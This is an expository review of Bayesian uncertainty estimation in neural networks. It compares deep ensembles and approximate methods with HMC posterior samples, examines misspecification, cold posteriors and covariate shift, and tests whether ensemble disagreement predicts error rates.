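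Young turns the result into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the training range contains no information about the family, in which case the mutual information should almost never fall significantly. The test did not reject this hypothesis in any of ten runs with the two families above, and it rejected it in all ten runs with a pair of families that can be distinguished using the data. Because the test requires a known prior, it suits networks trained on synthetic data better than an ordinary image classifier.

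### Ensembles that agree to hedge

Exact posterior samples would measure the missing information correctly in the hidden-coin example, but ensembles of trained networks may not. Young proves this for two kinds of training.

One theorem concerns networks that take a small dataset as part of their input and predict a new label. They are trained on a great many datasets, each with its own hidden J. Prior-data fitted networks, which make predictions from tables, are an example.

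In the noisy version of the hidden coin, the true probability of a 1 at input 1 is either 0.1 or 0.9, and the dataset doesn't show which. A network that always answers 0.9 has an average log loss of 1.20, while one that always answers 0.5 has the lowest possible average loss, 0.69. Training therefore pushes every network toward 0.5, and once they all give that answer, the disagreement between them disappears. Young proves that disagreement disappears whenever there is a single best predictor and training converges to it, for any ensemble size and any of the common measures of disagreement.

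Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. The ensembles' mutual information averaged 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value was 0.368 throughout. The early figure was closer to the true value only because the networks' random starting weights happened to produce a spread of that size. With exact posterior samples, about half the networks would predict 0.1 and half 0.9, which gives the correct 0.368.

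The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so the trained ensemble is well calibrated and its total uncertainty is right. But the total is divided incorrectly, which a calibration test would not detect. Nearly all of the 0.693 nats appears as average entropy, which suggests that no data would help, although labels from input 1 could remove more than half of the uncertainty.

The theorem does not cover an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members all train on one dataset. In that case, fitting the labels at input 0 does not train a network to give an uncertain prediction at input 1, and its prediction there depends largely on how its starting weights generalize.

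### Ensembles that keep their starting noise

Young's other theorem covers this situation for a linear model with more weights than training examples and no noise in the answers. Infinitely many settings of the weights then fit the data exactly, and training stops at the first one it reaches.

Suppose each network in an ensemble has two weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has input (1, 0) and answer 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero and w₂ therefore has no effect on the error. For the query (0, 1), each network predicts its starting value of w₂. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the predictions across the ensemble is α².

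The right amount of uncertainty depends on what someone believed about w₂ beforehand. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation τ, the posterior variance of the prediction is τ², since the data contain no information about w₂. If α is 0.1 and τ is 1, the ensemble's variance is 0.01 when it should be 1, so it understates the uncertainty a hundredfold. Starting weights with α = 10 would overstate it a hundredfold. The general formulas are

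$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ensemble}} = \alpha^2 \, \| P x \|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{posterior}} = \tau^2 \, \| P x \|^2$$

where Px is the part of the query x that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. Young checked the ensemble formula with 60 weights, 20 training examples and 256 networks, using values of α from about 0.03 to 10. The median error was 1.9%. The two variances agree only if α equals τ, which amounts to drawing the starting weights from the prior. Randomized priors apply the same idea to networks.

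Young's conclusion that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure instead of the missing information is too strong for this model. Both variance formulas contain the factor ‖Px‖², which measures how far the query lies outside what the training data determine. Both variances are zero for the query (1, 0), and both are four times as large for (0, 2) as for (0, 1). The ensemble therefore ranks every query correctly, and multiplying its variance by a single constant would fix the scale. Without that correction, a fixed threshold would fail badly, and so would any comparison of ensembles with different starting scales. In a real network, the error may not be a constant factor, because the layers start at different scales and training also changes the features that later layers use.

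### When every available model is wrong

Even with exact sampling, disagreement can understate the error if the model cannot describe the true process. Suppose the true curve is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the model allows only straight lines. With plentiful data, the posterior narrows around the best-fitting line, y = x − 1/6. The table compares the standard deviation of the sampled lines' predictions with the error of the best-fitting line, assuming a flat prior and the correct noise level.

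| Training examples | Spread at x = 1 | Error at x = 1 | Spread at x = 2 | Error at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.17 | 0.053 | 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 0.17 | 0.0053 | 2.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.17 | 0.0005 | 2.17 |

With more data, the samples agree more closely on the same wrong answer. Their spread is larger at x = 2 than at x = 1, so disagreement shows that the query at x = 2 is riskier. But even with 100 examples, the spread there is about forty times smaller than the error.

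As Simeone and Romano describe, the posterior narrows around the parameter setting closest to the true process in KL divergence. If no setting matches the process exactly, even the closest one is partly wrong, but mutual information is still close to zero once the data have singled it out.

A flexible network can fit x², so this failure is easy to avoid, but other assumptions in the likelihood can also be wrong. If a dataset contains every photograph ten times and the likelihood treats the copies as independent, the posterior narrows as though there were ten times as much information, and its spread is too small by a factor of about three. The prior can also be misleading. If the prior in the hidden-coin example gives J = 1 a probability of 0.99, the mutual information is only 0.056 nats. It stays at that value even when J is 0, because data from input 0 never correct the prior.

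Simeone and Romano review a generalized posterior that multiplies the log-likelihood by a factor λ, which makes it less sensitive to modeling errors when λ is below 1. With λ = 0.01, the sampled lines would spread ten times as widely, but still too little at x = 2 with 100 examples. The spread would also keep shrinking as data accumulated while the error stayed the same, so no fixed λ can solve the problem for a model with the wrong shape.

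### Bias that looks like noise

Some of the error does show up elsewhere if the model learns the noise level as well. Jiménez and colleagues use a known result for models that predict both a mean and a variance for each input. If the true mean is f(x), the predicted mean is f̂(x) and the true noise variance is σ²(x), the learned variance tends toward

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2 + \sigma^2(x)$$

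because the model cannot distinguish its own systematic error from noise. At x = 1 in the straight-line example, a sufficiently flexible noise estimate would rise from 0.1 to about 0.19. The total uncertainty may then cover the error reasonably well, but nearly all of it counts as aleatoric, so a reader would conclude that nothing can be done. At x = 2 there are no training examples and hence no errors to learn from, so even the total may be far too small.

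Neural networks can have the same problem even when they are able to represent the true curve. Jiménez and colleagues tested ensembles on a sine wave, and regularization (penalties and other restraints that keep networks from fitting noise) smoothed out its fastest oscillations. The ensembles' noise estimates were high in that region, although it has almost no noise. With 500 training examples, a deep ensemble's variance averaged 0.004 over the test inputs, a spread of about 0.06, while its systematic error averaged 0.10. The error is larger than the spread, but by less than it appears in their results table, which lists the variance next to an unsquared error.

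Some of the methods Jiménez and colleagues tested overestimated the variance they got from retraining on new datasets, although they write that every method underestimated it. With 100 examples, retraining gave a variance of 0.041, while variational inference gave 0.079, HMC 2.1 and a Laplace approximation 4.2. They attribute the higher estimates to a failure to learn the true process, which is plausible because the HMC run put the average noise level at about 9, when the true level is never above 1. Their advice to treat disagreement as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty therefore suits the ensembles and dropout they tested, but not a sampler that has failed to fit the data.

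### Should bias count as uncertainty?

Jiménez and colleagues classify systematic error as epistemic uncertainty because a better model or weaker regularization could reduce it. On this view, every estimate based only on parameter samples is incomplete, because it omits systematic error, which can't be computed without knowing the truth.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-Language Model Agents*, describe two schools that disagree about how to classify the error of a model class that is too simple. One counts whatever remains after unlimited data as aleatoric, including this error, so it would call the straight line's error at x = 1 aleatoric. The other objects that a better model class would remove the error, so it is not irreducible.

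Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply to Jiménez and colleagues that bias is not uncertainty at all. They imagine drawing outcomes from the model and scoring them by how probable they are in reality. Write p for the true distribution. The average logarithmic loss then splits into three parts:

$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \sum_y p_s(y)\ln p(y) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p) \;+\; I \;+\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s)$$

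The last two terms are the mutual information and the average entropy, which can be computed from the samples alone. The KL term is the bias, which depends on p. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.6 and every sample gives 0.9. The mutual information is zero, the average entropy is 0.325 and the bias is 0.226, for a total of 0.551. Alamri and colleagues regard the bias as a check of the model against reality and think an uncertainty estimate should not include it.

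They also argue that whether disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty depends on how the networks are used. If an engineer will deploy one network chosen at random, disagreement is uncertainty about which one it will be. If the engineer deploys the average of all of them, the same quantity is part of the entropy of a single combined model. Calling it epistemic is therefore a choice based on what the prediction is for, and does not follow from the formula.

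This argument is mostly about terminology. If a doctor sees five networks agree on a diagnosis, it makes no practical difference whether their shared error is called missing epistemic uncertainty or something other than uncertainty. Both sides accept that the samples cannot reveal this error. Jiménez and colleagues recommend measuring bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that uncertainty alone doesn't show whether a model deserves trust. However, held-out data can only expose bias on inputs similar to those held out, so it would reveal the straight line's error at x = 1 but not at x = 2.

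### Faults that better sampling can remove

An ensemble can be confidently wrong because the posterior is misleading or because the ensemble represents the posterior poorly, and these problems have different remedies. In the hidden-coin and two-weight examples, the exact posterior gives the right answer, so better samples would fix the problem. In the straight-line example, the exact posterior is itself misleading, so even a perfect sampler would have the same problem, and only a different model, likelihood or prior would help.

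The smoothed sine wave could result from both the model or prior and the ensemble's approximation to the posterior. A penalty on large weights acts as a prior, so the exact posterior would share any bias it causes, but not bias from stopping training early or getting stuck at a poor fit. One way to separate these causes is to run a nearly exact sampler on the same model and data. If its samples disagree where the ensemble members agreed, the ensemble missed part of the posterior. If they agree on the same wrong answer, the error comes from the model or the prior.

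*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) separates the two by design. It takes the inputs of real datasets, draws a function at random from a chosen prior, and adds noise to the function's outputs to produce the training answers. Updating the same prior on those answers gives a reference posterior that is correct unless the code has errors or the sampler has not converged. Otherwise, any difference between a method's uncertainty and the reference is the method's error. Alamri and colleagues report that in these tests the estimates from methods such as dropout and deep ensembles followed the variance but responded only weakly to bias. Bias here means the gap between the network's prediction and the mean of the reference posterior. Averaging enough exact posterior samples would remove this gap but not the straight line's error.

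The two kinds of fault can also partly cancel. With 10,000 examples in the straight-line problem, a bad sampler that exaggerated the spread by a factor of about 80 would match the error at x = 1 and do much better in a test there than exact sampling. At x = 2, the same sampler would understate the error by a factor of about five. So a method that does well on familiar inputs may approximate the posterior poorly, and it may not do well on unfamiliar inputs.

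## Experiments with near-exact posterior sampling

Comparing a fast approximate method with a nearly exact sampler on the same model and data lets researchers test separately whether disagreement among true posterior samples is useful and whether the fast method reproduces it. These comparisons are clearest on small problems, where researchers can compute the reference answer in two independent ways and check the results against each other.

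### Two clusters with a gap between them

Curves drawn through two clusters of points should run close together at each cluster and spread apart in the gap between them. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that two popular approximations, dropout and mean-field variational inference, cannot produce this pattern in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent normal distribution.

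With dropout on the hidden units, the first-layer weights stay fixed and the output weights wᵢ vary independently. The variance of the output is then

$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\max(0,\, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

where aᵢ(x), the input to hidden unit i, changes linearly with x, and b is the output bias. Each term in the sum is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other. A sum of such terms is convex, so between any two points it never exceeds the higher of its values at those points. If the sampled networks agree at both clusters, they must agree everywhere on the line between them. In mean-field inference the first-layer weights vary too, and the limit is a little looser. On some lines, including those through the origin, the variance at a point nearer the origin than both ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends.

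The cause is that both approximations make the weights vary independently. Suppose three hidden units compute max(0, x + 1), max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and their output weights are z, −2z and z, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network's function is then a tent of height z at x = 0 that falls to zero at x = −1 and x = 1, so its variance is 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends. If the weights keep their individual variances of 1, 4 and 1 but vary independently, the variances at x = −1, 0 and 1 become 0, 1 and 8. The variance at x = 1 grows because the hidden units' contributions no longer cancel there.

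Foong and colleagues then checked whether the exact posterior shows the pattern. They gave a network with 50 hidden units two clusters of points in the plane and computed two sets of reference predictions, one with HMC and one with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose posterior can be calculated exactly, and the Bayesian network approaches one as its hidden layer gets wider. The two sets of predictions were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident there as at the clusters.

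Networks with two or more hidden layers can escape the limit in principle, because both approximations can then match any continuous mean and variance to any accuracy. But training did not find settings that achieve this. In deeper networks, the standard deviation was often about a tenth of the reference value in the gap and somewhat too high at the clusters. In one test, Foong and colleagues started training from settings that already gave the right spread in the gap, and further training removed it. The training objective is therefore at least partly responsible.

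The missing uncertainty matters when a program uses disagreement to choose training data. Foong and colleagues started with 5 random examples from a ship propulsion data set of 11,934, then 50 times added the example with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the final test error, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer, chosen by variance | One hidden layer, chosen at random | Three hidden layers, chosen by variance | Three hidden layers, chosen at random |
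|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, infinite width | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Choosing by variance cut the error to a third or less with the exact posterior. With mean-field inference in the shallow network, choosing by variance made the error six times larger, because the program never labeled any points in several clusters near the center of the data, between the other clusters. The exact posterior's uncertainty was useful here, and the approximations lost it. But Foong and colleagues picked this data set because active learning with approximate methods had failed on it, and they did not run HMC, which would have taken too long at each of the 50 steps. They also scaled the prior to the width of each layer. With a standard normal prior on every weight, the outputs of a network with four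 hidden layers of 50 units have a standard deviation of about 1,000, and the posterior might be far less useful.

### HMC on an image classifier

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on networks of practical size. Their main example was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images so that the data divided evenly among 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. To keep the likelihood well defined, they used no data augmentation and replaced the batch normalization layers, which make the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch.

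On a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, a simulated path whose length is π/2 times the standard deviation ends at a point independent of its start. Izmailov and colleagues used the prior's standard deviation to set this length, because most weights in a large network keep roughly the spread of the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps. Three chains each discarded their first 50 samples and kept the next 240, leaving 720. Every step needs a full pass through the data, so all 870 samples took about 61 million epochs. The deep ensemble in the same study had 50 networks, rather than the usual five or ten, and took 25,000 epochs in total.

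To check convergence, Izmailov and colleagues compared the variance across all the chains with the average variance within a single chain. A ratio near 1 means one chain covers about the same range as all of them together. On CIFAR-10, 91% of the predicted probabilities had a ratio below 1.1. For a network that classified movie reviews as positive or negative, 98% did. Most weights also had small ratios, but some had very large ones, so the chains were exploring different parts of parameter space. This is harmless if those parts give the same predictions, as they do when networks differ only in the order of their units. For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. Chains that all miss the same region would still pass these checks, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule this out.

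They then used the HMC samples as the reference for methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method's averaged prediction has the same top label as HMC's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it is 0.1 for predictions of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). For HMC itself, both scores are computed by comparing one chain with the other two.

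| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
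| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |

One HMC chain gives a different label from the other two on 6% of the test images, so the deep ensemble's 91.5% agreement with HMC is fairly close to the best score any method could expect. Mean-field inference scores lower, although it is more obviously a Bayesian method. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble also beats the Langevin and stochastic-gradient HMC samplers on total variation for clean images, but it is slightly behind both in their own figures. Every method agrees much less with HMC on corrupted images, so agreement on familiar inputs is a poor guide to agreement on unfamiliar ones.

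Both scores depend only on the averaged prediction, so the table doesn't show whether deep ensembles reproduce the posterior's disagreement. Izmailov and colleagues did illustrate that disagreement by plotting the probability that each of 100 HMC samples gave to the correct label for eight test images. For some images the probability was always near 1, but for others it jumped between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one sample to the next, so single samples were often confidently wrong although their average was reasonable. In a regression test with three separate ranges of training inputs, two chains gave almost identical uncertainty bands, narrow near the data and wide elsewhere, and the true curve stayed within three standard deviations. That test favored the sampler because the true curve came from the same network design and prior.

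For a test on unfamiliar images, Izmailov and colleagues ranked images by a different score, the confidence of the averaged prediction (the probability of its top label). HMC reached an AUROC of 0.857 on photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 other classes, and 0.881 on house numbers, compared with 0.853 for the deep ensemble on both. This small advantage can't be attributed to disagreement, because the confidence of an average falls both when the samples conflict and when each sample's own prediction has low confidence.

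### Why exact sampling did worse on corrupted images

The corrupted photographs had 16 kinds of damage, including noise and blur, at five strengths. HMC was six percentage points more accurate than one ordinary network on clean photographs. It was no more accurate than that network on the corrupted ones, where the deep ensemble was six points more accurate than HMC. With the strongest pixelation, HMC labeled 44% of the images correctly and the ordinary network 69%. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggested that when approximate Bayesian methods do well on such images, it may be because they approximate the posterior poorly. The results in the table only partly support this, because mean-field inference is further from HMC than the ensemble is, yet less accurate on corrupted images.

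Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, identified a way that covariate shift can harm Bayesian model averaging. In MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, with value 0, in every training image. The weight on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero during training, so it never affects the likelihood, and its posterior is identical to its prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the same weight to zero. If noise later brightens the corner pixels, the ordinary network's output doesn't change, but each posterior sample multiplies the noise by a weight drawn at random from the prior.

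A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the effect. Let the prediction be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + w\,x_2)$$

where x₂ is a corner pixel that was 0 throughout training and w has a standard normal prior. The data have already fixed the weight on x₁ at 1. The table gives the predictions for x₁ = 1 as the corner gets brighter.

| Corner pixel x₂ | Ordinary network (w = 0) | Averaged prediction | Standard deviation across samples |
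|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.76 | 2.08 |

If 100 such pixels all had the value 1, their random contributions would have a combined standard deviation of 10 and overwhelm the signal from x₁. Each member of a deep ensemble behaves like the ordinary network because the penalty pulls its w to zero. Without a penalty, each member would keep its random starting value of w.

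Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some linear combination of the inputs is constant across the training data. A pixel that is always black is a special case. If two neighboring pixels always have equal values, for example, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior spread, and it affects predictions once noise makes the pixels unequal. If a pixel is always 1, the data can determine the sum of its weight and the bias, but not the two separately. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, the argument applies to the patches that the filter covers.

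To test this, they measured how widely the handwritten digits vary in each direction of input space. Along directions with almost no variation, the first-layer weights of the HMC samples had nearly the same distribution as the prior, while ordinary training had set them close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt HMC badly but barely affected the ordinary network. Along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two were similarly robust. The theory also explains which corruptions hurt HMC. Random noise, which breaks the relations between pixels, hurt it a great deal. HMC stayed competitive when images were shifted, rotated or sheared, which mostly preserves those relations.

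These results concern the accuracy of the averaged prediction, and disagreement may be much more reliable. In the one-unit example, the average gets worse as the corner gets brighter, but the spread across samples also grows. This warning is correct because the training data contain no evidence about what a bright corner means, just as labels at one input contained none about Young's hidden coin. People know that a few bright specks don't turn a 3 into an 8, but the standard prior does not include that knowledge. If the corner did matter, the ordinary network and the ensemble would be wrong without any warning. A user who set aside inputs with high disagreement might therefore do well with HMC even where its accuracy is poor, though neither study tested this.

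Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose to put the missing knowledge into the prior. Their prior for the first-layer weights is

$$\mathcal N\big(0,\; \alpha\,\Sigma + \epsilon I\big)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, ε is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. In any direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε. If ε is 0.0001 in the one-unit example, w has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a corner pixel of 3 changes the prediction by about 0.03 instead of 2.

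With this prior, HMC was about as accurate as a deep ensemble on many corruptions, but it was still less accurate than an ordinary network on photographs with altered contrast. The prior helped little by itself for a convolutional network on handwritten digits, so Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues had to add another that limits the sum of the weights in each filter. Changing the prior also makes the samples agree on inputs that break the patterns of the training data. This agreement is appropriate if the new variation is irrelevant but dangerous if it matters, and accuracy does not measure that danger.

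### The dispute over cold posteriors

In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that the posterior itself was a poor guide to prediction. They sampled from a distribution proportional to

$$\big(p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}$$

which is the ordinary posterior at temperature T = 1 and a sharper, "cold" one at lower temperatures. At T = 1 their networks predicted worse than a single ordinary network, and cooling improved them a good deal. If that were a general fact, disagreement among exact posterior samples would have a weak claim to be the right measure of uncertainty.

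Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran Wenzel's code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but reduced it from 84.3% to 80.8% without. These runs used the normalization from the HMC experiments, but removing augmentation also reversed the effect of temperature under the usual normalization. In their own HMC runs on movie reviews, a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures they tried.

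Their explanation is that augmentation shows the network many altered copies of each image while the likelihood still counts the image only once. The data then count for less than they should, so the posterior is too wide, and cooling narrows it. For a bell curve, T = 0.1 shrinks the standard deviation to about a third. Sampling with augmentation at T = 1 should therefore produce somewhat too much disagreement. Cooling may still help on corrupted images. In one small network for handwritten digits, it made HMC about as robust to noise as ordinary training. In the tests by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, however, it helped with some kinds of noise, hurt with brightness and stripes, and made no significant difference on average across the corrupted digits.

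### What sampling studies have changed since 2021

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) still describes HMC as the principled reference for approximations that need less computation, provided that HMC draws enough samples and its step size is well tuned. The 2021 chains may not have met the first condition. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) note in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* that later work questioned whether those chains explored the whole posterior.

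The claim most in doubt is that one long chain is nearly as good as several. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) supports it in one example, where combining HMC runs from ten random starts did not help explore different regions of the posterior. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, however, treats the No-U-Turn version of HMC as unable to explore the many regions sufficiently. Sommer and Rügamer write that recent work on the kinds of model studied in 2021 emphasizes running many chains in parallel much more. They also criticize both usual convergence checks, because checks on weights are uninformative when many weight settings compute the same function, and checks on predictions can favor chains that are misleadingly alike.

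If the 2021 chains missed some regions of the posterior, the 720 samples may understate its disagreement, and part of the distance between HMC and the deep ensemble may come from error in the HMC reference.

The good results on small regression problems have held up, with some conditions. In 2021, HMC matched or beat the other methods on nearly all of the five data sets tested. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues later found lower error than with a deep ensemble on all six of their data sets, after discarding the chains that failed. The failures included networks with SiLU units, a smooth activation function that the 2021 image classifier also used. They concluded that a prior that ignores layer size contributes to such failures, so success with one combination of network, prior and path length does not guarantee success with another.

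Jordahn and colleagues tested whether adding the posterior's spread around each member improves an ensemble. For each of several tasks involving photographs, sentences or molecules, they trained 30 networks and fitted a distribution around each one with SWAG or a last-layer Laplace approximation. They ranked five methods by the log probability of the correct answers, with 1 as the best rank. Adding the spread helped single networks a great deal, with an average rank of 1.4 for SWAG and 4.6 for the plain network. With 20 networks, the plain ensemble did best, with an average rank of 2.2, compared with 3.1 for SWAG and 3.4 for the Laplace approximation. The added spread still helped slightly on out-of-distribution tests, but it often made predictions on familiar inputs worse.

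This result seems to conflict with Sommer and Rügamer, who credit the success of sampled ensembles to exploration around each member. The two claims are compatible if the quality of the local samples matters. Jordahn and colleagues used fitted distributions, which can put samples where the posterior probability is low, whereas a well-tuned chain follows the shape of the posterior there. Their result is therefore evidence against fitted local approximations in large ensembles, but weaker evidence about the true posterior around each member.

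The bias of the minibatch samplers that came closest to HMC in 2021 depends heavily on the posterior. Sommer, Diao and colleagues tested samplers on distributions with known answers. On a funnel-shaped distribution with noise correlated between parameters, their rescaled sampler had a squared bias of 0.004, against about 0.14 for both Langevin dynamics and stochastic-gradient HMC. On a banana-shaped distribution with the same kind of noise, the advantage almost disappeared, at 0.070 against 0.074 and 0.085. A sampler can therefore be close to exact on one posterior and clearly biased on another, and its bias on a real network's posterior is unknown.

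Sommer and Rügamer collected results on larger networks, but none of the scores measures agreement with HMC. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues planned to make their HMC samples public. Others could then compute the mutual information of all 720 networks on each test image and compare it with an ensemble's, without repeating the 61 million epochs.

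## Tests of whether disagreement predicts the error rate

Measuring a classifier's error rate on new data normally requires labels. The rate at which two networks predict different classes can be measured without labels, so it can be used to estimate the error rate if the two rates are close. In several tests they have been surprisingly close. These tests compare rates over a whole test set, so disagreement can do well in them even if it is poor at identifying which inputs are misclassified.

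### Pairs of networks on familiar images

Suppose two networks each label a share ε of the test images wrongly. Their disagreement could be anything from 0, if they give identical answers, to 2ε, if they never err on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that it is usually near ε. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on separate random parts of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 until each network fit its own part perfectly, and varied the number of training images to get both accurate and inaccurate pairs. Across this range, the share of test images on which a pair agreed was close to either network's accuracy. The same was roughly true of kernel methods, an older kind of classifier, and of decision trees on 92 small data sets.

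It isn't obvious why two networks would agree with each other about as often as they agree with the true labels. If each is right half of the time on a ten-class problem, one might expect them to agree with each other less often, since each network's predictions are a separate noisy copy of the true labels, or more often, since similar networks tend to make similar mistakes.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the match between disagreement and error rate mostly holds even when the networks share their training images, which should make them agree more. The table gives their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training images.

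| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
| Training images only | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the images only | 0.335 | 0.302 |

Changing only the order of the training images produces almost as much disagreement as changing the starting weights. Jiang and colleagues also varied the width, depth and batch size of the networks, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. The error was typically 90–100% of the disagreement when the training images differed and 100–130% when they did not, so disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble, whose networks share the same training images, tends to be somewhat lower than the error. R² and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, were generally above 0.85, partly because the analysis pooled networks trained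 with and without data augmentation. Within either group, R² was about 0.7 and tau about 0.6.

Results under distribution shift were mixed. Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly equaled error except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. For networks that started from random weights, the match was often worse.

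### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Their argument treats each network's output as a vote for one label and the share of votes as the ensemble's confidence. With two labels, A and B, it goes as follows:

1. Take all the inputs on which a share q of the networks vote A.
2. Draw two networks at random. They disagree if one votes A and the other B, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
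3. If the vote shares are calibrated, A is the true label for a share q of these inputs.
4. A randomly drawn network is wrong if the label is A and it votes B, or if the label is B and it votes A. The probability is again q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
5. The two rates are equal for every q, so they are equal over the whole test set.

Suppose 90% of the networks predict A. If A is right 90% of the time, disagreement and expected error are both 0.18. If A is right only 60% of the time, disagreement is still 0.18, but expected error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42.

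This proof concerns the error rate of a randomly chosen member, not that of the ensemble's majority vote. In the calibrated case, the majority vote is wrong 10% of the time, and the disagreement rate overestimates that error rate by 80%.

The equality also does not hold for single inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal considered a simple explanation in which every network gets the easy images right and guesses at random on the hard ones. Two guessing networks would agree with each other as often as either matched the true label, so disagreement and error would be equal on each image. Their experiments ruled this out, because many images had more disagreement than error and many others had less. This is consistent with the proof. Among the inputs with 90% of votes for A, the average error is 0.1 on those labeled A and 0.9 on those labeled B, while disagreement is 0.18 on all of them.

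Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof for any number of labels. Write p̄_k(x) for the share of votes for label k on input x, and p(k | x) for the true probability of that label. Then

$$\text{disagreement} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \sum_k \bar p_k(x)^2\Big], \qquad \text{error} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\bar p_k(x)\Big]$$

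Disagreement is therefore the error rate the ensemble would have if the true labels followed its vote shares. The same equality also holds for a single network with calibrated probabilities if one draws two labels at random from its output.

For that reason, Kirsch and Gal describe this disagreement rate as a measure of total uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty. A hard vote names a single class and has no entropy, so noise in the labels can show up as disagreement between networks. In one of Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, networks were trained to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, with 30% of the training cats relabeled as objects. A network that fit those labels perfectly classified about 30% of new cats as objects. If two such networks do this independently of each other, they disagree on about 42% of new cats (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and none of that disagreement comes from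 a lack of knowledge about cats.

### The objection that the argument is circular

Real ensembles are only roughly calibrated, but Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between error and disagreement is at most a calibration error summed over all the labels. For the CIFAR-10 networks with different training images and starting weights, this bound was 0.044 and the gap was 0.012. For those that differed only in starting weights, the bound was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030. Both the bound and the gap were larger for the second group, and the bound was more than three times the gap in each.

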